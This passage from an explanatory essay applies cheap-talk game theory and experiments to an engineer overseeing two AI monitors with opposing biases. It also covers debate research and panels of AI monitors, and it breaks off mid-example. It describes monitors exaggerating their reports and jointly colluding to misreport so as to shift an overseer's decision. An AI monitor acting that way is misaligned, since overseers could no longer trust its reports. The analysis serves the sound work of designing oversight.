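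In the 1989 equilibrium, an engineer who receives the same two reports believes that θ could be anything and masks 0.5. The security monitor wants exactly that when θ is 0.6, so it gains by understating θ. The monitors' biases, their knowledge and the engineer's powers are the same in both equilibria. The loss is 16b³/3 in one and zero in the other because the engineer believes different things after a disagreement, which changes what the monitors report.

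Krehbiel (2001) replied that the signaling in Krishna and Morgan's main result seems "distinctly less plausible" than in earlier legislative models. Krehbiel also cites empirical work that found restrictive rules more often where committees were more heterogeneous. If the open rule revealed everything such committees know, a majority would have little informational reason to adopt a restrictive rule.

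An engineer who could set the response to the two reports in advance, for instance in the software that combines them, wouldn't need to hold the strange belief. This isn't possible in the models, because the overseer decides only after reading the reports.

### Proposals under the closed rule

Under the closed rule, the privacy monitor writes the masking plan, and the security monitor comments on it but can't propose its own. The existing policy again masks 0.5. In both the 1989 and the 2001 equilibrium, the engineer accepts a plan when the monitors agree and keeps the existing policy when they don't. The difference between the two equilibria comes from what counts as agreement.

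In the 1989 paper, Battaglini and colleagues explain, the monitors agree when the proposal is exactly b above the second specialist's figure. With b = 0.1, a plan to mask 0.4 and a comment of 0.3 count as agreement, because the gap allows for the privacy monitor's bias. In the 2001 paper, the two numbers must be identical. The results for b = 0.1 are as follows.

| State θ | Masking in the 1989 equilibrium | Masking in the 2001 equilibrium |
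|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | θ + 0.1 | θ |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | θ + 0.1 | 2θ − 0.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2θ − 0.7 | 2θ − 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2θ − 0.7 | θ |
| Above 0.8 | θ + 0.1 | θ |

The entries with 2θ are compromise proposals. Suppose θ is 0.7, so the privacy monitor's target is 0.8 and the security monitor's is 0.6. The existing policy is 0.1 from the security monitor's target, so the security monitor would block any plan above 0.7. In the 1989 equilibrium, the privacy monitor proposes 0.7, and the security monitor supports the plan because it is indifferent between the plan and the existing policy. The engineer gets exactly the right masking, although it is neither monitor's target. When the privacy monitor proposed plans without a second monitor to comment, every log with θ between 0.6 and 0.8 got masking of 0.9.

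The 2001 equilibrium also has compromises below the existing policy. At θ = 0.35, the privacy monitor wants masking of 0.45 and could get 0.5 by provoking a disagreement. Masking of 0.35 would not prevent this, but masking of 0.4 does, because 0.4 and 0.5 are equally far from the monitor's target.

The engineer's loss is b² − 8b³/3 in the 1989 equilibrium, compared with b² + 16b³/3 when the closed rule involves only one specialist. In the 2001 equilibrium it is 4b³/3, and the masking is right on average. (The 1989 formula holds only up to b = 1/6, where the range of compromises reaches the top of the scale.)

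No equilibrium under the closed rule can reveal everything. Suppose again that the existing policy is 0.5, the proposal is 0.6 and the comment is 0.5. The engineer can choose only 0.6, which rewards the privacy monitor if it exaggerated, or 0.5, which rewards the security monitor if it understated. The rule allows no third option that would punish both. Krishna and Morgan find that full revelation becomes possible again under a modified rule, in which both specialists make proposals and the overseer picks one of them or the status quo.

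### The arrangements compared

The table gives the engineer's loss under each arrangement, using the most informative equilibrium for the single adviser.

| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Advice from one specialist | 0.0308 | 0.0608 |
| Full delegation to one specialist | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Delegation with a cap at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |
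| Two specialists, open rule, 1989 | 0.0053 | 0.0427 |
| Two specialists, closed rule, 1989 | 0.0073 | 0.0203 |
| Two specialists, open rule, 2001 | 0 | 0 |
| Two specialists, closed rule, 2001 | 0.0013 | 0.0107 |

Battaglini and colleagues give 0.0187 for the 1989 closed rule at b = 0.2. Their formula includes compromises for states up to 1.1, although the highest possible state is 1. Stopping at 1 gives 0.0203, which doesn't change the ranking.

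At a bias of 0.2, listening to both monitors in the 1989 open-rule equilibrium gives a loss of 0.0427, which is worse than delegating the decision to one of them and accepting its bias. The two approaches give equal losses at a bias of 3/16, or about 0.19. Delegation with a cap does better still, overtaking the 1989 open rule at a bias of 0.15. Consulting both sides is therefore not necessarily the safe choice for an overseer who gives up when advisers disagree. When the monitors are far apart, they leave the engineer uninformed in almost every state.

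Whether the engineer should accept the closed rule also depends on the equilibrium. In the 1989 results, the closed rule lowers the informational loss at b = 0.1 from 0.0053 to 0.0037, but adds a distributional loss of 0.0036 because the privacy monitor gets its preferred outcome on many logs, so the open rule is better overall. Above a bias of 1/8, the closed rule is better because the open rule loses so much information. With a single specialist, the pattern is reversed, and the overseer prefers the closed rule at small biases and the open rule at large ones. In the 2001 results, the open rule is better at every bias up to 1/4.

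Theory alone can't settle which equilibrium an overseer should expect, so we need experiments to learn which one people play. But the zeros in the table depend on conditions that are easier to examine theoretically.

### When monitors misread the state

Both equilibria assume that the monitors see θ perfectly. Suppose each makes a tiny independent error, so that the privacy monitor reports 0.51 and the security monitor reports 0.50. To deter lies, the engineer in the 2001 equilibrium cannot set the masking anywhere between 0.31 and 0.70. A difference of 0.01 between the reports therefore moves the masking by almost 0.2.

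If the errors go the other way, so that the privacy monitor reports 0.50 and the security monitor 0.51, the engineer can safely mask anything between the two reports, because neither monitor would lie in the direction it dislikes. The engineer therefore overreacts only when the privacy monitor's figure is higher, which happens half the time if the errors are independent and symmetrical. Each overreaction adds about (2b)² to the loss, for an average of 2b². At b = 0.1 that is 0.02, twice the loss from delegating to one monitor.

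The 1989 engineer does worse with such errors. Taken literally, the rule is to ignore any reports that differ, so if readings are never exactly equal, the engineer always masks 0.5 and the loss is 0.083. A tolerance for small differences would avoid this, but each monitor could then exaggerate by up to the tolerance without being caught.

These calculations assume that everyone keeps behaving as if there were no errors. Ambrus and Takahashi study a requirement they call *diagonal continuity*, under which the decision must be close to what it would have been without the errors whenever the specialists' observations are close to each other. The jump from 0.5 to about 0.3 violates this requirement, and no fully revealing equilibrium can satisfy it when the specialists have opposing biases on a single scale. The smallest jump that deters both specialists is about 2b, no matter how close their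 reports are.

Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, describe more recent equilibria that come arbitrarily close to full revelation on a single scale. These equilibria still hold when there is a small probability that a specialist sees a random number unrelated to the true state. But they too fail the test of small errors, because two nearly identical observations can lead to a decision far from both.

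With AI monitors, a rule that treats every mismatch as a lie would mostly punish misreadings.

### When the overseer doesn't know the biases

The engineer can get full revelation knowing only the direction of each monitor's bias and an upper limit on its size. If the privacy monitor wants at most 0.2 more masking and the security monitor at most 0.2 less, a response that deters monitors with biases of 0.2 will also deter milder ones, because any outcome that would reward a mildly biased monitor would also reward a more strongly biased one in the same direction.

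Meyer and colleagues show, though, that without a limit on the size of the biases, two specialists with opposing biases on a single scale can't reveal everything. However far the engineer moves the masking, a sufficiently biased monitor could still prefer the result to the truth.

If the engineer isn't sure which way a monitor leans, the response has to deter the monitor whatever its bias, so fewer responses will work. Meyer and colleagues study this case for several decisions at once, where the possible responses depend on the shape of the set of available policies.

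### Specialists biased the same way

Suppose both monitors want too much masking, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. The engineer can learn θ by following the lower of the two reports. Exaggerating accomplishes nothing, because the engineer then follows the other monitor's honest report, which is lower. Understating lowers the masking, which neither monitor wants.

Krishna and Morgan (2001) made this observation in *A Model of Expertise*, and Meyer and colleagues generalized it to several dimensions as the *min rule*. The rule has none of the weaknesses of the opposing case. The engineer needs to know only that both monitors lean toward more masking, not by how much. Small errors also have small effects. If each monitor's error is spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the lower report is about 0.003 too low on average, far less than a jump of 0.2.

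The rule depends on the monitors acting separately. If both report 0.1 too much, the lower report is 0.1 too high, and both are better off than if they had told the truth. Equilibrium rules out only lies that benefit a monitor when the other is honest. The incentive to be honest is also weak here, because a monitor loses nothing by exaggerating alone. Monitors with opposing biases would find it harder to collude, because any joint lie moves the masking away from what one of them wants.

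Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium reveals everything when the overseer consults the specialists one after the other. For example, suppose the overseer follows the lower report, θ is 0.5, and both monitors have a bias of 0.1. The first reports 0.6. The second reads this report, also wants 0.6, and confirms it. With sequential reports, a second specialist with the same bias doesn't help the overseer. This is a good reason for the engineer to collect the monitors' reports in parallel and keep each monitor from reading the other's report until both have answered.

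### Several decisions at once

So far, the monitors have disagreed about a single number, but their views may be easier to use when there are several decisions. Suppose the engineer must choose how much of the data to mask and how long to keep the copy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The privacy monitor would mask 0.1 more than the engineer would, but keep the copy for the same time. The security monitor would keep the copy for 0.1 longer than the engineer would, but mask the same amount.

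The engineer can let the security monitor's report determine the masking and the privacy monitor's report determine the storage time. Neither monitor then has a reason to lie. If the privacy monitor misreported the right storage time, it would get a storage time it considers worse and no extra masking. The two monitors answer different questions, so they can't contradict each other, and the engineer doesn't need to decide what a contradiction would mean.

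Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that with more than one specialist and more than one dimension, full revelation is possible for almost all combinations of biases, however large the conflict of interest. Each specialist's bias can be drawn as an arrow from the overseer's preferred combination of decisions to the specialist's. The overseer lets each specialist influence the outcome only at right angles to its arrow. With squared losses, any such move away from the overseer's preferred combination takes the outcome farther from what the specialist wants, so the specialist reports the truth.

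Suppose, more realistically, that the privacy monitor wants 0.1 more masking and 0.1 less storage time than the engineer does. The two then have no conflict over changes that raise or lower masking and storage time by the same amount. The engineer can let the privacy monitor control those changes and let the security monitor control a different combination of the two settings.

The method fails when the two arrows lie on the same line. If the security monitor wants 0.1 less masking and 0.1 more storage time, the engineer can trust both monitors about the same combination of the two settings, and neither about the rest. Almost any small difference between the arrows would restore the mathematical result, but the method may still be too sensitive to errors to help the engineer. If the security monitor instead wants 0.12 more storage time, the engineer can in principle learn everything. But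 if that monitor then overestimates the right masking level by 0.01, the scheme changes the masking by 0.06 and the storage time by 0.05. Privacy and security monitors may well have nearly opposite biases, since the measures that protect customers also tend to hinder investigators.

### Limits on the available decisions

Battaglini's construction also assumes that the overseer can carry out any combination of decisions the reports call for. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate the difficulty using the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more spent on education, a right-wing analyst wants more spent on the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. In Battaglini's construction, the right-wing analyst's report determines education spending, the left-wing analyst's report determines military spending, and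 healthcare gets the remainder.

However, spending can't be negative, so the policymaker can't follow both analysts if their figures add up to more than the budget. This would never happen if both were honest, but the policymaker still needs a response to it that doesn't reward lying. That means deciding what to believe after incompatible reports, a problem that having several dimensions seemed to remove.

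Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the set of possible states is bounded, small biases still permit full revelation. For full revelation to remain possible however large the biases are, the specialists must share a worst policy. On the engineer's two scales, if both monitors want more masking and longer storage, the worst outcome for both is no masking and no storage, and the engineer can choose it whenever their reports disagree. If one monitor wants more masking and shorter storage and the other wants the reverse, they share no worst outcome, and full revelation becomes impossible once either monitor's bias exceeds 1/2 on both scales.

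For some sets of available policies, small errors are a problem even when the biases are slight. If the set is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, like a disc, and the biases don't point in exactly the same direction, no fully revealing equilibrium satisfies diagonal continuity. Near the edge, the engineer has no room to make a small change that both specialists dislike. Corners in the set can help. Meyer and colleagues prove that when biases may be arbitrarily large, a fully revealing equilibrium that tolerates small errors exists whenever any fully revealing equilibrium does, under fairly mild conditions on the possible biases. This is consistent with the result for smooth edges, because a bounded set without corners has no common worst policy.

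Having a second specialist matters as much as having a second dimension. Ambrus and Takahashi cite Levy and Razin (2007), who found many cases with several dimensions in which a lone specialist reveals less as its bias grows, until it reveals almost nothing. Under mild conditions, two specialists whose biases don't point in completely opposite directions still reveal some information, however large those biases are, even when the equilibrium must be robust to small errors.

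Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that the bounds on decisions matter more than the number of dimensions. On an unbounded scale, the engineer could always find a response harsh enough to deter a lie, even with only one decision to make. But real decisions have bounds. The amount masked can't go below zero, and an overseer who can only allow or block has hardly any room to punish.

### Choosing between rival proposals

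Sometimes the overseer can't combine reports and must use one specialist's work unchanged. For example, the two monitors might each write a masking script that the engineer has no time to edit. In *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb study two experts who observe the state with independent errors and each propose an action. The overseer, who starts with no information about the state, must choose one of the proposals and can't alter it.

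In the main equilibrium, competition makes the experts exaggerate instead of pulling them toward what the overseer wants. The overseer expects inflated proposals and picks the lower one. Each expert's proposal is therefore most likely to win when that expert has underestimated the state, so each raises its proposal to compensate. Bidders in an auction face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

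Suppose both experts have a bias of 0.1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each adds 0.156 to its reading, 0.1 for its bias and 0.056 to compensate for the winner's curse. The lower of the two readings is 0.056 too low on average, so the chosen proposal is on average 0.1 too high, as it would be if one expert decided alone. But choosing between two proposals filters out some of the error, so the overseer's loss is 0.017, compared with 0.020 for delegating to one expert.

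When two experts have biases of 0.1 and −0.1 and the same errors, the one who leans high almost never wins. It therefore adds 0.34 to its reading, because a win would mean that it had probably read the state far too low. The other expert subtracts about 0.10, the size of its bias. The overseer picks the second expert's proposal about 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.020, so the first expert contributes almost nothing. Ambrus and colleagues show that the overseer does better with two experts who share a bias than with two who have opposite biases of the same size. The engineer's two monitors are therefore a poor pair if one of them has to do the job, though they might be good as a pair of advisers.

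A second expert can help even when the first has no bias, because its proposal adds another reading of the state. The overseer can also reduce exaggeration by paying a bonus to the expert whose proposal wins. With equally biased experts, a moderate bonus brings the chosen proposal closer to the state on average, but too large a bonus makes the experts undercut each other until the chosen proposal is too low. When the biases are large and opposite, the overseer can also commit to picking the higher proposal some of the time. The expert who leans high then moderates its proposal sharply, because the overseer might carry out an inflated one.

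## Tests with people and in Congress

Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted in 1989 that when two specialists have opposing biases, the overseer stays uninformed about the middle of the scale, while Krishna and Morgan predicted in 2001 that the overseer learns everything. Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions by having students play the game. The results were closer to the 1989 prediction, but adding a second specialist helped the overseer much less than either analysis predicted.

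### A committee in the laboratory

The main treatments had 320 participants, all undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In the two-specialist versions, the computer formed groups of two specialists and one overseer, and reshuffled the groups every round. Participants kept the same role for all 30 rounds.

Each round began with a random state between 0 and 100, which only the specialists saw. One specialist earned the most if the decision was 10 or 20 points above the state, depending on the treatment, and the other if it was the same distance below. Both sent the overseer a number, the overseer made a decision, and then everyone learned the state.

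The three arrangements were the open rule with two specialists, the closed rule with two specialists, and the open rule with one. Under the closed rule, the specialist who leaned high made the proposal, and the status quo was 50.

The table compares the overseer's average loss with the predictions. Losses are squared distances on the 0 to 100 scale, so 100 here equals 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. An overseer who chose 50 every time would lose 833. (For the 1989 closed rule at a bias of 20, the table gives the published prediction of 187, not the 203 that results from stopping at the top of the scale.)

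| Arrangement | Bias | 1989 prediction | 2001 prediction | Observed loss | Informational part | Distributional part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialists, open rule | 10 | 53 | 0 | 94 | 93 | 1 |
| Two specialists, open rule | 20 | 427 | 0 | 307 | 301 | 7 |
| Two specialists, closed rule | 10 | 73 | 13 | 131 | 87 | 44 |
| Two specialists, closed rule | 20 | 187 | 107 | 368 | 326 | 42 |
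| One specialist, open rule | 10 | 308 | 308 | 134 | 125 | 10 |
| One specialist, open rule | 20 | 608 | 608 | 383 | 377 | 6 |

The overseer lost more information under all three arrangements when the biases were larger. This counts against the 2001 equilibrium for the open rule, in which no information is lost at either bias. That equilibrium also requires honest reports, but at the smaller bias only 6% of reports from high-leaning specialists and 0.5% of those from low-leaning specialists were within half a point of the truth.

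The closed rule shifted decisions toward the proposer, as the 1989 analysis predicts. Decisions were about 6.5 points too high on average at both bias levels. Proposers asked for exactly what they wanted 70% of the time at the smaller bias and 53% at the larger. The final decision was within half a point of the overseer's ideal in only 2% to 3% of rounds.

Overseers were fairly good at judging which proposals to accept. They accepted nearly every proposal below 50, but at the smaller bias they rejected more than half of those between 50 and 70. Accepting low proposals made sense because a specialist who leans high and still proposes 40 has probably seen a state of about 30, and at that state everyone in the group prefers 40 to the status quo.

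The closed rule did not transmit more information than the open rule, contrary to the 1989 analysis's prediction. Its informational loss was slightly lower at the smaller bias and slightly higher at the larger one, but neither difference was statistically significant. The closed rule also added a distributional loss, so overseers did better under the open rule, though the evidence for this is weak at the larger bias.

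The experiment didn't include delegation, but the overseer's loss under it can be calculated. A single specialist who always chose their own ideal decision, up to the limit of 100, would have given the overseer a loss of 93 at the smaller bias and 347 at the larger. Two specialists under the open rule did about as well as delegation at the smaller bias and somewhat better at the larger. The closed rule did worse at both.

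### Exaggeration and the confusion effect

In the 1989 equilibrium, a second specialist should have cut the open-rule loss from 308 to 53 at the smaller bias. The loss in the experiment fell from 134 to 94, and the difference was not significant. Much of the shortfall arose because single specialists revealed more than the theory allows, as in Cai and Wang's earlier experiments, which left less for a second one to add. At the larger bias, pairs of specialists did better than the 1989 prediction, but single specialists beat the prediction for them by more.

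The pairs exaggerated a great deal. In more than 95% of rounds, one specialist reported a number above the state and the other reported one below it. Their reports were 48 points apart on average at the smaller bias and 75 at the larger. If both had named their ideal decisions, the reports would have been at most 20 and 40 points apart, respectively. Many specialists reported 0 or 100, the ends of the scale. At the larger bias, some low-leaning specialists reported 0 for states as high as 70, and some high-leaning ones reported 100 for states not far above 20.

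Overseers tended to choose something near the average of the two reports, which works badly near the ends of the scale. Suppose one specialist shifts its report up by 40 points and the other shifts its report down by 40. If the state is 50, the reports are 90 and 10, and their average is correct. If the state is 80, the reports are 100 and 40, because reports can't exceed 100, and their average is only 70. An overseer who knew the pattern would ignore the report of 100 and add 40 to the other one. This may partly explain why, at the larger bias, decisions rose by only 0.6 points for each one-point increase in the state.

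Battaglini and colleagues also describe what they call the *confusion effect*, in which an overseer with two conflicting reports sometimes ignores both and picks 50, as if there had been no reports. An overseer with only one report usually follows it. At the larger bias, about 11% of decisions were within half a point of 50, although only 0.5% of the states were. Overseers chose 50 more often with two specialists than with one, but the difference was significant only at the larger bias.

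Some overseers who chose 50 may not have been making a mistake, although the name of the effect suggests they were. If one specialist reports 0 and the other 100, the state could be almost anywhere in the middle, and 50 is a sensible choice. The data don't separate overseers who froze from those who correctly saw that the reports told them little. Even at the larger bias, only a minority of decisions were at 50, so the effect probably explains only part of the missing gain.

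For an engineer with two monitors, the remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Software that combines the reports would help if people freeze when reports conflict. But if the reports are uninformative, no method of combining them will help, and the engineer has to change what the monitors report.

### How much four sessions can show

Participants in one session play with each other repeatedly, so their decisions aren't independent. Battaglini and colleagues therefore compared session averages, with four per treatment. For the single specialist, they got four by splitting each of two sessions in half. Eight averages can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest p-value a one-sided test can give is 1/70, or about 0.014. That happens only when every average in one treatment is above every average in the other. The comparisons between the two biases passed this test.

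The gain from a second specialist did not, as the session averages at the smaller bias show.

| Arrangement | Loss in each session, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Two specialists, open rule | 71, 83, 101, 122 |
| One specialist, open rule | 88, 93, 149, 207 |

If we pair each session in the first row with each in the second, two specialists did better in 12 of the 16 pairs. A result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 17% of the time. At the larger bias they did better in 13 of the 16 pairs, which would occur by chance 10% of the time. "No significant gain" is therefore a fair description of the tests, but it doesn't mean that the second specialist contributed nothing. The average loss was about 30% lower with two specialists at the smaller bias and 20% lower at the larger, where the 1989 prediction was only a 30% reduction.

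Another 233 people took part in variations on the experiment, some in groups that stayed together for the whole session. The broad patterns were the same. One variation changed the closed rule so that the second specialist could report a range instead of a single number. At the smaller bias, the overseer's loss fell to 75, almost exactly the 1989 prediction and significantly below the loss with one specialist, but at the larger bias it was still 351.

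So the form of the second opinion may matter, but most experiments provide little evidence about it. According to *numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, most of them restrict messages to literal values of the hidden fact, whereas a monitor can also write a paragraph explaining its figure.

### Other experiments with several specialists

A second specialist has helped more clearly when there were two things to decide. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested a simple version of Battaglini's 2002 idea that each specialist can be honest about a different question. The overseer needed to know two facts, comparable to whether the logs are sensitive and whether engineers will need them for long. Overseers learned more from two specialists than from one. How much they learned depended on whether a specialist and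 the overseer had the same interests on one of the questions, and on how many messages the specialists could choose from. Each fact had only two possible values, though, so specialists couldn't exaggerate slightly.

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, also used several dimensions and found that overseers usually learned only part of the state, although in theory they could have learned all of it. The specialists exaggerated roughly as one fully revealing equilibrium predicts. The overseers relied on rules of thumb, which varied with the specialists' biases and were not always the best response.

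An earlier abstract of the study, on Caltech's *Linde Institute/Social and Information Sciences Laboratory (SISL) Seminar* page, attributes most of the problem to the overseers. The specialists' messages contained almost enough information for full revelation, and overseers extracted nearly all of it when it was clear from the biases which specialist to trust. When neither specialist was obviously trustworthy, overseers needed to use a specialist's report on one dimension to interpret its report on another, but tended to treat the dimensions as separate choices. A person reading two monitors' reports on masking and storage time could easily make the same mistake. Software might do better, provided it is given the biases.

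In these experiments, the overseer knew the specialists' biases. In Minozzi and Woon's experiment, the biases were private, and communication broke down over time. Participants did not play an equilibrium. They exaggerated more as the experiment went on, which was only partly explained by the usual models of people who think only a few steps ahead or gradually learn what to expect. Specialists seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but they did so less than would have maximized their payoff. They also responded too little to their own bias and to what their rival had done before.

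Battaglini and colleagues note that overseers in that experiment also averaged the reports, which gives specialists a reason to exaggerate more and more. Suppose one specialist wants the decision 10 points above the state and the other wants it 10 points below. If the second reports 10 below, the first has to report 30 above to get the decision it wants. The second then has to report 50 below, and the first 70 above. This continues until one reports the top of the scale and the other the bottom, and the average is 50 whatever the state is. Participants exaggerated less than this, which is probably why the reports stayed useful for a while.

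### Are committees representative of Congress?

Political scientists have tested two predictions of the informational theory in Congress. The first is that committees will be fairly representative of the chamber, because extreme committees convey less information. The second is that the chamber will be more willing to restrict amendments when the committee is moderate.

A committee whose members differ sharply from the rest of the chamber is called a *preference outlier*. Krehbiel argued in the early 1990s that committees are broadly representative of the chamber. The main rival view, associated with Barry Weingast and William Marshall, is that committees exist to divide up benefits. On this view, farm-state members control farm policy, urban members control housing, and each side can count on the other to keep the bargain, so committees should be preference outliers.

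Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that most committees in most Congresses are not outliers, and took this as support for the informational theory. Other researchers have disputed the point, and Battaglini and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting. The question is hard to settle partly because the usual scores place members on a left-right scale by their votes on every subject. An agriculture committee could be average on that scale and still want much larger farm subsidies than the chamber does.

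The evidence on restrictive rules is no more settled. Krehbiel and two critics, Douglas Dion and John Huber, debated it in three articles in the same journal in 1997. The share of special rules that restricted amendments rose from 15.7% in 1975–76 to 44.6% in 1985–86, for reasons that seem to have little to do with expertise. By then, reforms of the early 1970s had turned the Rules Committee, which writes these rules, into an arm of the party leadership. Committees probably did not become moderate enough in ten years to explain the increase.

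### The 2012 study of House votes

*Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (Ambrus, Sándor and You, 2012) provides the most direct test. In its model, a bill's informed sponsor advises a committee, which then makes a proposal to the floor. The floor should use a closed rule unless the sponsor's bias is large. When the bias is small or moderate, it should also pick a committee that leans the same way as the sponsor.

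Ambrus and colleagues studied 541 votes on final passage between 2001 and 2011. They measured a sponsor's bias as the distance between the sponsor's voting score and the majority leader's, on a scale from −1 to 1, and counted any rule that tightly limited amendments as closed. The estimated chance of a closed rule fell from more than 90% for sponsors close to the majority leader to 60% for those 0.45 away.

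This matches the prediction, but the pattern is fragile. It was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between committees and between Congresses. They argue that this adjustment is too strict, since few committees received many rules of both kinds within one Congress. But the pattern also lost significance when they used the Speaker's score instead of the majority leader's, and it almost disappeared with a different set of scores.

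Using the majority leader to represent the floor is a more basic problem. In the theory, the floor is the median member, who is usually more moderate than a party leader. In the Republican years of the study, nearly every committee chair had a more moderate score than the majority leader, so a sponsor with a large measured bias might be a centrist. If party leaders protect the bills they like from amendment, closed rules would go to sponsors who resemble the leader, and the data would look much the same.

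The result on committees held up better. In the sample, 175 bills went to several committees, a little more than three on average, and the House put one in charge of each bill. The lead committee was the one closest to the sponsor's position for 128 of the bills, or 73%, compared with about a third expected by chance. The link between the sponsor's leaning and the committee's remained after all the changes in method. The theory predicts this link, but it may also arise because members who specialize in a subject tend to have similar views about it. Kenneth Kollman gave a similar explanation for why lobbyists and committees tend to lean the same way.

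Ambrus and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of rule were common at most levels of bias and that other considerations must matter too. They cite a review by Tim Groseclose and David King, who compared four theories of committees with the known facts about Congress and found that no theory fits all the facts.

### What committees report

Committees also write reports, which are closer to a monitor's messages than votes are. Lowande and Weiss (2024), in *The Politics of Predicting the Future*, used a language model to classify the conclusions in House and Senate committee reports from the 106th to the 116th Congress. They distinguished statements about the past from predictions and recommendations.

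Reports by members of both parties contained about three more conclusions about the past than one-party reports, which contained about 1.5 more predictions. Lowande and Weiss suggest that opponents who write a joint report leave out whatever they can't agree on, and predictions are harder to agree on than facts. One-party reports were no more likely than joint reports to make recommendations.

The same might happen if an engineer asked the privacy and security monitors for a single joint report. The report would probably be accurate about what the logs contain but vague about how an intruder might use them. Separate reports would keep the predictions about intruders, along with the bias in those predictions.

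### Why Congress can't settle the question

None of this evidence shows what committee members privately knew. When an agriculture committee asks for a large subsidy, the record contains the request and the vote, but not the members' honest estimate of farm incomes. Later income figures don't help much, because a committee that turned out to be wrong may still have reported what it believed. Without that estimate, nobody can tell the informational loss from ordinary mistakes.

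The House also chooses the rule for each bill. If bills under closed rules turn out differently, the cause may be the rule or whatever led the House to choose it.

In the laboratory, researchers know the state because they drew it, and they assign the rules themselves. Experiments on AI models have these advantages and others. A researcher can put the state in a monitor's prompt, record every report, and rerun the same case with only the rule or the bias changed. Researchers can also do thousands of runs, which makes small differences much easier to detect than with four sessions. But if all the runs use one model, the results are evidence only about that model.

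### Language models in the two-specialist game

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the two-specialist game with language models. The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues has only one specialist. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of cheap talk, in which two models exchange messages before each round of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The messages made the models far less likely to switch actions between rounds. But neither model knew anything about the game that the other didn't, and there was no overseer to advise.

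*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) comes closer in structure. It used a GPT-4o agent for each person to simulate 365 groups in which a leader heard from several advisers and made the final decision. But it was designed to reproduce the answers of human groups, so it did not test how opposing biases affect advice.

Delegating oversight to specialized monitors most closely resembles *debate*, in which two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges significantly more accurate, while consultancy made them more confident but no more accurate. Results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines.

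*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, for AI judges assessing claims about Covid and the climate, a single adviser helped more than debate when it was right but did serious damage when it was confidently wrong. Debate was safer, especially for the weaker of the two judges. How much debate helps also seems to depend on the kind of question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which debate beat consultancy (advice from a single adviser) when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic.

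These results are more favorable to a second specialist than those from Hong Kong, but differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Debaters can quote evidence and point out each other's mistakes, so their arguments aren't pure cheap talk. The judge also has to pick an answer and can't choose the middle of a scale. Debaters who must defend an assigned answer have a more extreme bias than a monitor with a bias of 0.1 toward more masking.

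In the simplest experiment with language models, each of two models would report the state plus its own bias if it behaved as single models did in the benchmark. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1 and a state of 0.5, the reports would be 0.6 and 0.4, and an overseer who averaged them would be right. The overseer wouldn't need to know the size of the biases, as long as they were equal and opposite. A more useful experiment would train the models on how the overseer responds. They might then start to exaggerate more and more to counter each other, as people do, in which case averaging would stop working.

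## Panels of AI monitors

Whether nine monitors are more useful than two with opposite biases depends on how the monitors differ. A new monitor that has different goals may offset the biases of the others, while one that makes the same mistakes mostly repeats what the overseer has already heard. Researchers have mostly studied differing goals and shared mistakes separately, and the two lines of research reach very different conclusions about how useful a panel is.

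### Goals that cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) study a user who consults several AI models, each with its own goals, before making a decision. They prove that competition between the models can serve the user about as well as a single model with exactly the user's goals, even if none of the competing models comes close to sharing those goals. The main condition is that the user's goals are close to a weighted mix of the models' goals.

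Write u(a, θ) for how good decision a is for the overseer when the state is θ, and Uᵢ(a, θ) for how good it is for model i. There must be a constant c and weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, such that

|w₁U₁(a, θ) + … + wₖUₖ(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

for every decision and every state. The number ε measures how far the best mix is from the overseer's goals. The overseer doesn't have to know the weights, which only need to exist.

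The engineer's two monitors meet this condition exactly. With biases of 0.1 and −0.1, their payoffs are −(a − θ − 0.1)² and −(a − θ + 0.1)². The average is −(a − θ)² − 0.01, which is the engineer's payoff minus a constant, so ε is zero. Biases of different sizes can also meet it with different weights. If the security monitor's bias were −0.05, the weights would be 1/3 for the privacy monitor and 2/3 for the security monitor.

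The theorems' guarantee can be worthless when two monitors lean the same way. Suppose one is biased toward 0.1 more masking and the other toward 0.2 more. The best mix puts all the weight on the first, and ε is 0.2. Under the theorems, the overseer can still fall short by up to 2ε, or 0.4, while an engineer with no information loses only 0.083.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models built by drug companies. Each model's objective is the patient's benefit plus a bonus when the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If the bonuses are equal and every company has a model, each prescription adds a bonus to exactly one model's objective. The average of the objectives is therefore the patient's benefit plus a constant, even though every model is biased.

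### A judge and two lawyers

A simple courtroom example shows how competition works. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer know who is guilty, but the judge doesn't. The payoffs are as follows.

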